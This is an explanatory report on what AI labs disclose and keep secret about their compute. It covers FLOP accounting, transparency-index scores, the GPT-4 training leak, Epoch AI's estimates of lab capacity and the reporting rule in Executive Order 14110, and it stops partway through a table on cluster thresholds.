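# What AI labs should disclose about their compute, and what they should keep secret

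## Which facts about compute are at issue, and who wants them

Compute is the computing power used to develop and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, and it is one of the main inputs to modern AI. The companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, are usually called AI labs, and they spend billions of dollars a year on compute. They know how many chips they use, where the chips are, how much compute went into each model and how they split their capacity between research and paying customers. They publish a little of this, report some of it to governments and keep most of it secret. Regulators, forecasters, investors, people who live near data centers, rival companies and foreign governments all have reasons to want to know more, and the labs have reasons to refuse at least some of them.

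### The units

An AI model consists mostly of numbers, often billions of them, and training sets them. A computer repeatedly runs examples through the model, measures the error and adjusts the numbers slightly. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A model's training compute, also called the size of its training run, is the total number of FLOP used to train it. The Perceptron, a neural network from 1958, took about 700,000 FLOP to train. *Please Report Your Compute*, a viewpoint article in *Communications of the ACM*, put the largest run of early 2023 at up to 3 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly 40 billion billion times as many.

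Labs do this arithmetic on specialized chips, mostly from the American company Nvidia, though Google and Amazon also design their own. The same chips later run the finished model for users, which engineers call inference. A chip's speed is the number of FLOP it can perform per second. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses "cluster" for any amount of compute that works as a single system. In practice a cluster is usually thousands of chips wired together in one large data center. Engineers often describe such a data center by its IT power, which is the electricity its computers can draw, in megawatts or gigawatts, excluding cooling and other overhead.

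Chips vary widely in performance, so a chip count alone is a poor measure of compute. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, which expresses a chip's performance as a number of Nvidia H100s, which launched in 2022. The research organization Epoch AI calculates it for its *AI Chip Sales* dataset by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Chips process 8-bit numbers faster than 16-bit numbers, which are more precise. According to the technical reference page *Hardware Assumptions and Units*, an H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and about 989 trillion at 16 bits. Mixing the two puts an estimate off by a factor of two, on top of its other uncertainties.

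H100-equivalents also work less well for inference, because it depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute had grown 2.6-fold. A lab's total in H100-equivalents is therefore a fair guide to how much training it could do, but a poorer guide to how many customers it could serve.

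### Eight facts and one formula

The arguments over disclosure concern at least eight separate facts.

| Fact | Usual measure | Who presses for it most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total chips | H100-equivalents | Forecasters, rivals, foreign states |
| Chip types | Product names and numbers | Export-control officials, rivals |
| Locations | Sites and their operators | Neighbors, foreign states |
| Power | Megawatts or gigawatts | Neighbors, forecasters |
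| Training-run size | FLOP | Regulators, forecasters |
| Compute allocation | Share of chip time for research, training, safety work and customers | Regulators, rivals |
| Spending | Dollars per year | Investors |
| Future orders | Dollars or gigawatts, with dates | Investors, rivals |

A lab can't decide about these one at a time, because arithmetic ties them together. The main link is this:

training-run size = number of chips × speed per chip × utilization × time

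Utilization is the share of a chip's theoretical top speed that a training run achieves. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, and some chips fail.

Suppose a lab trains a model on 100,000 H100s for 90 days at 40% utilization. Each chip can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second, so the cluster's peak is about 10^20 FLOP per second and its actual rate is about 4 × 10^19. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, that comes to roughly 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

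Anyone who knows all but one of the quantities in the formula can calculate the missing one. If the lab publishes the 3.1 × 10^26 figure, a rival that already knows about the 100,000 chips and the 90 days can calculate the 40% utilization. That may be the number the lab most wanted to hide, since it measures how good its engineers are at keeping a huge cluster busy. An outsider who knows everything except utilization, and guesses it is between 30% and 50%, can estimate the run at between 2.3 and 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP without any help from the lab.

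*Please Report Your Compute* describes another way to calculate the same total, by counting the operations that the model's architecture requires over the whole of training. This is generally more accurate, but it requires details of the model that labs now rarely publish. The article also warns against reporting hardware and training time instead of FLOP. The formula also requires utilization, which those two figures don't provide.

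Outsiders can also infer other facts about a lab's compute from its power capacity and spending. OpenAI disclosed that it had 0.2 gigawatts of data-center capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts these figures to about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents. The conversion depends heavily on which chips OpenAI is assumed to have used, because newer chips do more with each watt. The estimates work out at about 2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent in 2023 and 1.1 in 2025. A power figure is therefore much more useful to someone who also knows the chip types. Epoch AI then checked the result against press reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and got a broadly similar answer. If OpenAI had an average of about a million H100-equivalents that year, the spending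 and chip figures together imply a price near $1.80 per H100-equivalent per hour, a commercial term that neither figure reveals alone.

A lab's total compute puts only a loose upper limit on the size of any one training run. A stock of 1.7 million H100-equivalents running for a year at 40% utilization could perform around 2 × 10^28 FLOP, some seventy times the training run in the example. To estimate a run's size, an outsider needs to know how the lab allocates its compute, which is much harder to observe than a building or a power line. Ownership is also a poor guide to how much compute a lab can use. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about five million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, but roughly half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and Google DeepMind shares the rest with uses such as recommendation systems. Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of the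 compute they use.

### Why two honest counts can differ

A lab that wants to publish its training compute has to decide which computing to count. The narrowest count covers only the final training run, which is the main figure *Please Report Your Compute* recommends reporting. The paper notes that including earlier experiments would be more rigorous but harder.

The final pre-training run (the long first stage of training) makes up a larger share of costs at some labs than at others. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) includes cost figures from two companies. IBM reported spending $10 million on its Granite 3 8B model, including $2 million on the final run. The rest went on data processing, experiments and later training stages. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, reported a total of $7–8 million, with about $6 million spent on compute. Wan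 and colleagues interpreted this as roughly 80% for the final run. Disclosing only the cost of the final run would therefore reveal a fifth of IBM's spending and, on that interpretation, most of Writer's.

Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, creates a bigger gap. If a lab uses 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train a teacher and then 3 × 10^25 to train a smaller model on its outputs, including the teacher makes the smaller model's compute count eleven times as large. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) gives the real example of V3, a model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek. Its widely quoted $6 million budget leaves out the compute used for R1, the stronger model from which V3 partly learned.

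Casper and colleagues found only two earlier sets of public guidelines, and these disagree on whether to count teacher models. The European Commission's draft guidelines of June 2025 count them, along with data preparation. The guidelines of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, allow a developer to leave the teacher out. Casper and colleagues agree with the Commission here and would also count discarded branches of training and repeated computation. They would exempt openly available resources that a developer got for free, unless the developer itself had released them shortly before, since a lab could otherwise publish a half-trained model and start counting from zero. They would also exempt work whose only purpose is to reduce risks to society, so that counting rules don't penalize safety testing.

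That last exemption looks hard to police, because plenty of work makes a model both safer and more useful. They propose a report that lists each activity and justifies each exemption in a way an auditor could check. This is sensible, but they acknowledge that a more detailed report gives the regulator more sensitive information. Unlike a single FLOP figure, which reveals little about a lab's methods, an itemized account comes close to describing how the lab builds its models.

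### Who wants what

Regulators mostly want to know the size of training runs, partly because some laws attach duties to runs above a set threshold. Sastry and colleagues explain that compute appeals to regulators because it is easier to track than data and algorithms, which are easy to copy and hard to trace. AI chips are physical objects that draw a lot of power and are made by a handful of companies, so officials can detect and count them. The paper describes several ways governments could learn more about compute, including estimates based on public information, mandatory reports from AI developers and cloud providers, an international registry of chips, and monitoring of what the chips are doing.

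Forecasters want the same number for another purpose. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, separates two sources of AI progress: more compute, and better know-how in using it. Chip factories and electricity grids take years to build, so progress that comes mainly from compute would run into physical limits, while progress from know-how would face far fewer. Forecasters need training-compute figures to tell the two apart, but companies have released no recent ones for the leading models. Outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30, and about half of notable models lack even an estimate. *Please Report Your Compute* found that training compute doubled about every six months in the deep-learning era. At that pace, a thirtyfold error equals nearly two and a half years of growth, enough to reverse a conclusion about which source mattered more.

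Investors mainly want to know whether a lab's revenue will cover its compute bills. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times its 2025 figure. Future orders matter at least as much as current spending, because a lab that has committed to buying gigawatts of capacity must pay even if demand is lower than expected. Labs often announce these figures themselves, since a large order signals confidence.

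Neighbors of a data center want to know how much that building will draw from the local grid and water supply, so a company-wide total is of little use to them. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that data-center investment has strained the grid and contributed to higher energy prices, and that ten of the thirteen companies studied published none of the key information on environmental impact.

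Rivals want to know what a competitor can train next, and how efficiently. They already estimate each other's capacity. An internal OpenAI memo, for example, put Anthropic's at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Foreign governments want to compare national capacity and to know whether export controls, which limit the chips that may go to certain countries and companies, are working. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The Chinese government therefore has an interest in how the United States uses its share.

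### Why labs keep quiet

Competition is the most widely applicable reason for secrecy. A published training-run size, set beside the model's test scores, shows how much capability the lab gets from a given amount of compute, which is its algorithmic efficiency. If that efficiency is high, competitors learn that a better method exists and is worth looking for. Figures on how a lab allocates its compute show how hard it is pushing its next model. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies with large infrastructure investments may see compute as a "core competitive differentiator" and deliberately stay opaque about it.

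Some of this information can qualify as a trade secret, meaning information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes steps to protect. Utilization fits this definition well because it is valuable, invisible from outside and easy to confine to a few staff. A data center the size of several football fields is hard to hide, so its existence fits poorly. A fact that becomes public permanently loses trade secret status, so a lab that is unsure whether to disclose a number has a reason to wait.

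Security is a separate reason for secrecy, because exact sites, layouts and suppliers could help someone sabotage a cluster or steal a model from it. This argument is strong for floor plans but weak for annual totals, and labs don't always apply it consistently. Eight of the thirteen companies that Wan and colleagues scored earned credit for describing their measures against model theft. Anthropic and Google are among the eight, although both cite security as grounds for withholding other information.

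The geopolitical reason concerns what governments would do with the facts. Chip types are the clearest example. *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* (2026), a study by the model-sharing platform Hugging Face of its 4,000 most-downloaded models, found only one notable lab, China's Zhipu AI, whose own documents recorded training on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. Other labs have reportedly used Huawei chips without saying so. A Chinese lab that names its chips might reveal how it got American ones, or how well the domestic replacements work. An American lab that publishes its compute totals gives Beijing a target to match.

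### Publishing, reporting and auditing

Confidential reporting and outside audits both fall between secrecy and publication, and treating them as the same thing causes a lot of confusion. Public disclosure makes a fact available to anyone, including rivals. Confidential reporting gives it to an official body that must keep it secret. This can satisfy a regulator, but it doesn't inform forecasters or neighbors, and the fact could leak from the official body. An outside auditor inspects a lab's records and tells others whether a statement about them is true, while keeping the records private.

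An audit can support either kind of disclosure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the company's own measurements, including one of compute allocation, and describes a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organizations with access like that of its internal risk teams. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a more formal audit, in which each company would log all its computing work in a database, auditors would check the log, and the public would see only the share of compute that went to each purpose. Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method is robust enough to verify an AI slowdown, which would give companies strong incentives to mislabel work, but they argue that extra measures could hold the error to about 6%.

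A lab can also publish the share of its compute that goes to each use. A statement such as "Two thirds of our compute goes to research" doesn't reveal the number of chips or the size of any training run unless the reader already knows the total compute.

### How much labs disclose now

The most systematic measurement comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023. Foundation models are large general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT. The 2025 edition, by Wan and colleagues, scored 13 companies on one flagship model each, using 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover the resources that go into a model, 30 the model itself and 36 its use. Seven companies prepared their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public documents. Two team members scored each indicator independently,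 agreeing 89% of the time, and the companies could then contest the results.

The average score was about 40 out of 100, against 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. These averages are not directly comparable, because 55 of the 100 indicators were new in 2025, only nine carried over unchanged, and the team deliberately made several stricter. The 2024 average was also high in good part because companies began submitting reports that year and released new information through them. But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, reported a training run of 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025, even though its overall score was among the highest. Only 7 of the 23 companies the team approached agreed to submit reports, compared with 14 of 19 the year before.

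Nine indicators concern compute: the size of the final training run, total compute (including research), training time, hardware, compute provider, energy, carbon, water, and internal allocation. Companies met 26% of them on average. IBM and Writer met all nine, DeepSeek met four, and no other company met more than two. OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Midjourney met none. Nine companies named their compute provider, which was the most commonly disclosed item. Only IBM and Writer disclosed the size of their final training run.

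Wan and colleagues conclude that this variation comes mostly from how much each company values transparency. That explanation is probably too simple for compute. They also found that the developers of the models with the largest estimated training runs disclosed least, and IBM's $10 million model was not on that scale. A company with little at stake in the competition to train the largest models gives up little by publishing its FLOP count. The scoring rules also let a company earn a point by stating that it lacks a figure and naming the supplier that has it, so a point does not always mean a published number.

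The 2025 edition appears to be the latest as of early December 2026. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a separate publication with a similar name, repeats the 2025 edition's finding of a decline. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) is the closest thing to an update. It applies 24 of the 2025 indicators to 41 releases whose developers share at least the finished model, with a cutoff of late August 2026. One would expect these developers to be the most forthcoming. Only two of the 41 releases met the criterion for final-run compute, and only two met the one for training time. Some of the others gave chip-hours or a compute budget but didn't explain the method, or didn't make clear which stage of training the number covered.

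## Leaked figures: GPT-4's training run and OpenAI's power capacity

AI labs used to publish far more than they do now. According to Albergotti (2024), in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation*, technology companies spent about a decade recruiting academics partly by promising that they could keep publishing. Google published the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all current language models, and OpenAI built its GPT series on it. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, the leading companies began asking staff to keep their results secret.

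OpenAI released its next flagship model, GPT-4, in March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the model's scores on dozens of exams but omits its size, architecture, hardware, training compute, data and training method. OpenAI explained these omissions in half a sentence, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4". It didn't say which reason applied to which omission, although a FLOP total reveals much less than a training recipe. It planned to share further details with outsiders who could advise it on how to weigh secrecy against the scientific value of disclosure.

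OpenAI wanted to show that it could predict a large model's performance from much smaller ones. It plotted the error of several models against their training compute and fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c, where L is the error, C is the compute, and a, b and c are constants. Using only runs up to 10,000 times smaller than GPT-4, the curve predicted GPT-4's error accurately. OpenAI set GPT-4's compute to 1 on the graph, so readers could see that the method worked but not how much compute any of the models used. Anyone who later learned GPT-4's FLOP total could therefore convert the whole axis to FLOP.

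### The GPT-4 leak

That total was circulating within four months. In June 2023 George Hotz, who founded the self-driving company Comma.ai, publicly described GPT-4's internal structure. Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of the AI software PyTorch, replied that he might have heard the same, and guessed that such information is "passed around but no one wants to say it out loud". On July 10 the research firm SemiAnalysis published a fuller account from "many sources", *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023), with the details behind a paywall. By the next day someone had copied them to Twitter and the text-sharing site Pastebin, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023).

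According to the copied text, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s, the Nvidia chip that preceded the H100, for 90 to 100 days. The chips ran at about a third of their peak speed, for a total of about 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP. The formula from the previous section is enough to check this. An A100 can perform about 3.14 × 10^14 FLOP per second at 16 bits, so:

25,000 chips × 3.14 × 10^14 FLOP per second × 1/3 × 90 days ≈ 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP

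With 100 days instead of 90, the answer is 2.3 × 10^25. The leaked total falls between the two.

The leaked total can also be checked by counting operations, using other details from the leak. GPT-4 was reportedly a "mixture of experts", a model that contains many sub-networks and uses only some of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). It had 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) each, and used two at a time. OpenAI trained it on about 13 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of models, gives a rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token, with two to run the model forward and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Six × 222 billion × 13 trillion is about 1.7 × 10^25 operations. This leaves out the parameters outside the experts, so the real total should be somewhat higher, as the leaked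 total is.

Both checks use numbers from the same leak, so they show only that the account is consistent. SemiAnalysis's later *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) repeats the 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP and the 90 to 100 days but puts the cluster at about 20,000 A100s. With a fifth fewer chips, utilization would have to be 40–44%. SemiAnalysis probably calculated the FLOP total from the model's design and data, which would explain why it stayed the same when the chip count changed. The total therefore looks more reliable than the utilization figure.

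Epoch AI lists GPT-4's training compute as 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and marks the estimate as low-precision. Its documentation uses GPT-4 as an example of the less certain "speculative" grade, for which the 90% interval extends a factor of 31 in each direction. That grade is based on the least certain of a model's compute, parameter count and dataset size, so it probably overstates the uncertainty about compute.

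### What rivals could do with it

The leak suggested that a rival would need 20,000 to 25,000 A100s for about three months to train a similar model, at a reported cost of $63 million. With 25,000 chips, that is a little over a dollar per chip-hour. The leak also suggested that OpenAI had used a mixture of experts, an idea that was nearly 30 years old and that Google had already applied to language models.

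The utilization figure was unremarkable. Epoch AI treats 30–50% as typical for large runs, and Patel and Nishball reported that labs were reaching 35–40% on H100s by 2024. A rival could conclude that OpenAI had no exceptional method for keeping chips busy, which is worth knowing but doesn't help anyone build a model. The leak contained little about how OpenAI selected its data, which experiments failed or how it made its runs so predictable, and its list of data sources was partly speculation.

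At least one competitor soon used GPT-4's undisclosed compute in its own publicity. Inflection, an American start-up, announced that it had trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI calculated that 40% of its own GPT-4 estimate would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than the 10^25 that Inflection had reported for its previous, weaker model. Either Inflection had become more efficient or it believed that GPT-4 had used at least 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Readers couldn't tell which, because OpenAI had not published GPT-4's compute.

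### Whether the secrecy protected anyone

Patel and Wong argued that OpenAI had kept GPT-4's design closed because others could replicate it, not because it endangered humanity. They expected Google, Meta, Anthropic and several Chinese companies to match GPT-4 soon. Less than a year later, Patel and Nishball wrote that every released model was roughly GPT-4 level and that Google, Nvidia and Meta had each used a similar or greater amount of compute.

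This doesn't show that the leak helped them, because they already had money and chips and knew that larger training runs tended to produce better models. Patel and Nishball also thought that some rivals had matched GPT-4's compute with an inferior architecture and gained no new capabilities from it. If they were right, the design was more useful to a competitor than the FLOP total, so OpenAI had a better commercial case for hiding the design. Hiding the total gained OpenAI at most four months, and less against any company whose staff had heard the gossip Chintala described.

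The safety reason is harder to apply to training compute. Nobody could act on the figure without tens of thousands of scarce chips, and the few organizations that had them were mostly OpenAI's competitors. Albergotti reports a serious safety objection to openness from the Berkeley researcher David Evan Harris, but it concerns downloadable models, whose safety features a malicious user can remove. Publishing a FLOP total carries no such risk. It might have encouraged rivals to race toward larger runs, but they were already doing that.

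The secrecy did more harm to people without contacts in the industry. Josh Albrecht, chief technology officer of the start-up Imbue, told Albergotti that it had held back academic research. In the spring of 2023, forecasters and officials had to guess GPT-4's training compute, while well-connected engineers at competing labs may already have known it.

The figure has also lost most of its competitive value. Lee (2025) estimated that one Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs of GPT-4's size every month (*Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*).

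### From 1.9 gigawatts to 1.74 million chips

OpenAI became more forthcoming about its total capacity once it had a reason to advertise it. In January 2026 its finance chief reported in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) that the company's capacity had grown from 0.2 to about 1.9 gigawatts between 2023 and 2025, while annualized revenue had grown from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. Friar argued that revenue tracked compute and that more compute would have brought in customers faster. This is an argument for investing in OpenAI, and it depends on the power figures. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that no other leading lab has directly disclosed its power capacity over time.

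Friar didn't say whether the gigawatts covered only the computers or also the cooling, or which chips they powered. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts the gigawatts into H100-equivalents by assigning a range to each unknown and running the calculation many times with values drawn from those ranges. The median is the middle result, and the interval contains 90% of the results.

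| Step | Median | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosed power, end of 2025 | 1,900 MW | fixed |
| Rounding to the nearest 0.1 GW | 0 MW | −34 to +34 MW |
| IT power or whole-facility power | × 0.99 | 0.73 to 1.05 |
| Accuracy of OpenAI's own figure | × 1.04 | 0.90 to 1.20 |
| Resulting IT power | 1,950 MW | 1,441 to 2,291 MW |
| Delay between chip sale and use | 1 quarter | 0.5 to 2 quarters |
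| IT power drawn outside the servers | × 1.14 | 1.00 to 1.35 |
| OpenAI's compute in H100-equivalents | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |

Most of the downside uncertainty in the estimate comes from what OpenAI meant by power. Epoch AI thinks there is a 90% chance that it meant IT power, partly because that is the figure the industry usually quotes. If OpenAI meant power for the whole facility, the computers would get less of the electricity, and the estimate would drop to just over a million H100-equivalents.

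The mix of chips matters about as much. With its share of other equipment, an H100 needs about 1,450 watts. A GB200, from Nvidia's next generation, needs about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.5 H100s. With 1,950 megawatts, OpenAI could run about 1.3 million H100-equivalents if it used only H100s, or about 2.4 million if it used only GB200s. Epoch AI assumes that the mix of chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia sold outside China that year, after a delay for installation. It also assumes that OpenAI kept using its older chips, since it reportedly rents on long contracts. Both assumptions are reasonable, but OpenAI could have received more or fewer of the newest chips than the average customer.

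Epoch AI's check against cloud spending uses press reports of $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. If spending grew steadily, it was running at about $25 billion a year by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated year-end rates like this one and divided them by the going rental price of chips, which gave 1.64 million H100-equivalents (interval 1.14 to 2.41 million).

This is a useful check because a mistake about the meaning of "gigawatt" wouldn't affect the spending estimate. The two methods agree less closely for the end of 2024, when the spending method gives 506,000 H100-equivalents and the power method gives 384,000. The intervals overlap, but the spending estimate is almost a third higher, which suggests that the close match for 2025 was partly luck.

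### OpenAI's figure for Anthropic

In April 2026, OpenAI sent investors an internal memo with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame". According to journalist Tae Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, the memo estimated Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts and put OpenAI's at 1.9. OpenAI expected Anthropic to reach 3 to 4 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and 7 to 8 by the end of 2027, and planned to reach 30 itself by 2030. Quartz (2026) noted that both companies were moving toward stock-market listings. Asked for comment, Anthropic pointed reporters to its finance chief's remarks about a new chip agreement, which neither confirmed nor denied the 1.4 gigawatt estimate.

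Epoch AI used the 1.4 gigawatts but gave it a wider margin of error, from 1.0 to 1.9. It also had to estimate a more varied mix of chips, because Anthropic rents Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPU chips as well as Nvidia's. It assumed about half of Anthropic's power went to Trainium2 chips, which deliver about 750 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with nearly 980 for the others. This gave 1.19 million H100-equivalents, with an interval of 0.84 to 1.72 million. Raising the Trainium2 share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%, so most of the uncertainty comes from the gigawatt figure.

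Spending data suggest that figure was too high, even though it came from a competitor trying to persuade investors that Anthropic was short of compute. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42% of OpenAI's total, but its power in the memo was about 74% of OpenAI's. If compute had been proportional to spending, Anthropic would have had only about 730,000 H100-equivalents.

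Estimates of data center capacity favor the memo. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and that a site in Mississippi that probably also served Anthropic held about 200,000 more. A total of 730,000 would leave only about 60,000 for the many Nvidia and Google chips that Anthropic rented elsewhere. Epoch AI suggests that spending could look low because Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, its Amazon and Google chips may have been cheaper, or the two companies may have counted differently.

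OpenAI's motive is therefore only a small reason to doubt its figure of 1.4 gigawatts for 2025. It is a bigger reason to doubt OpenAI's forecasts for Anthropic, because a forecast leaves more room for bias. In May 2026, Epoch AI cited outside forecasts that each company would have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year, well above the 3 to 4 that OpenAI had forecast for Anthropic a month earlier. By the time Epoch AI cited these forecasts, Anthropic had agreed to rent an entire data center from SpaceX, which owns the AI lab xAI.

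The comparison with OpenAI is also inconsistent. Cloud companies run both labs' models for their own customers. Anthropic pays for this computing and includes it in its costs, while OpenAI's gigawatts probably leave out what Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models. Epoch AI thinks including Microsoft's use could increase OpenAI's fleet by up to about a quarter. An investor who compared 1.9 with 1.4 gigawatts may therefore have underestimated OpenAI's lead.

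### The five labs compared

Epoch AI has made similar estimates for three other labs. All of them refer to the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents.

| Lab | Median | 90% interval | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips and an estimated share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | OpenAI's memo |
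| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips and an estimated share |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | Company statements about its sites |

OpenAI's median is higher than DeepMind's, but the intervals overlap so much that either could have been ahead. Relative to the medians, the intervals are widest for the labs inside Google and Meta, because Epoch AI has a fair idea of how many chips the parent companies own but not how many their AI labs get. For Google, it starts with about 5 million H100-equivalents and assumes that about 69% were installed and running. Google has said that half of its machine-learning compute serves its cloud business, and Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models use 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half. The result is 46% of 3.4 million, or about 1.58 million. For 2024, when Google hadn't published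 even the cloud share, Epoch AI calls its figure for DeepMind's share "a fairly unprincipled guess".

### Estimating a run with no figure at all

When nobody has leaked or published a figure for a training run, forecasters estimate it from indirect evidence. For one undisclosed OpenAI run, Epoch AI used satellite imagery of a Microsoft site in Arizona and an outside estimate to put the cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, then assumed the run had lasted 90 to 165 days. The high end of those ranges gives 4.6 times as much chip time as the low end. Forecasters also use casual remarks by executives. Epoch AI used a comment that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to estimate its training compute at between 1.1 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

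When even the figures needed to calculate training compute are missing, Epoch AI estimates it from test scores. For each test, it fits a curve relating compute to score, using models whose training compute is known, and reads off the compute that matches the unknown model's score. It then takes the median over all the tests. Epoch checked the method by hiding the known figures one at a time and trying to recover them, and the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2. For DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model trained with 10^24 FLOP, the method gave 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

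The method has three serious limitations. It assumes that the model was about as efficient to train as the models used to fit the curve, so a lab with better methods will appear to have used more compute than it did. Epoch AI declined to estimate Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro this way because it came out later than the other models, so the result would probably have been too high. The method also doesn't work for reasoning models, which do extra computing while they answer, so Epoch AI gave no FLOP figure for OpenAI's o1 and o3. Finally, forecasters can't use these estimates to study how much of AI progress comes from compute, because the estimates already assume a relationship between compute and performance. Official figures would be much more useful for that.

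### Numbers without context

A lab could reply that partial figures do more harm than no figures. The $63 million for GPT-4, for example, covered only the final run, so readers who took it for the cost of developing the model would have greatly underestimated that cost. Epoch AI has estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments, not final runs. Leaked plans also go out of date quickly. OpenAI gave investors a compute target of $600 billion in February 2026, but a July presentation put it at $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Anyone still using the February figure was 30% too low.

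The reply is right about the errors, but labs could easily prevent many of them. If Friar had written "IT power" instead of just gigawatts, she would have removed the main reason to think that OpenAI might have had only a million H100-equivalents. Rivals would have gained little, since they were already making their own estimates. Likewise, a lab that publishes a FLOP total can say that the total covers only the final run without revealing its utilization or data.

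The reply is stronger when the missing context is itself the valuable information. Explaining why GPT-4 needed 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP rather than half as much would have meant describing its architecture and training data, which OpenAI had a real commercial reason to keep secret.

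## The American reporting rule for large training runs and its repeal

In October 2023, seven months after OpenAI released GPT-4 without saying how much compute it had used, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Among other things, it directed the Commerce Department to require companies to report their largest training runs and computing clusters confidentially to the government. A later president can cancel an executive order with a signature, and President Donald Trump canceled this one on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

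### What companies had to report

Section 4.2 of the order, published in the Federal Register (2023), set out the reporting duty, which covered any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a large general-purpose model that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping a novice make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks or evading human control. The company had to describe its current and planned training, who held the finished model's weights (the numbers set during training), how it protected them from theft, and how the model did in red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm.

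Anyone who acquired, built or possessed a very large computing cluster, including a cloud company that trained no models of its own, had a separate duty to report the cluster's existence, location and computing power.

The order didn't explicitly require labs to report a training run's total FLOP, though Commerce could have requested it as part of the description of training. It also didn't mention chip types, spending or how a lab allocates its compute.

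Nobody can test a model's abilities before it is trained, so the order used compute as a stand-in until the Commerce Department set its own criteria. The reporting requirement for models applied above 10^26 training operations, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The requirement for computing clusters applied to machines in a single data center, linked at more than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical top speed of 10^20 operations per second.

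The order targeted the next generation of models. GPT-4's leaked total of 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP was about a fifth of the model threshold, and even in September 2024, Commerce wrote that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use".

Section 4.2 also directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large models on their machines. That provision relied on a different emergency law and belongs with the history of export controls.

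### The cluster threshold in chips and days

A cluster needs about 101,000 H100s to reach 10^20 operations per second at 16-bit precision. But the order counted "integer or floating-point operations" without stating a precision. The chips are twice as fast at 8 bits, so half as many are enough. Nvidia also advertises speeds "with sparsity", a technique that skips multiplications by zero and can double the speed again.

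| How the H100's speed is counted | Chips needed for 10^20 per second | Approximate IT power | Days to reach 10^26 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
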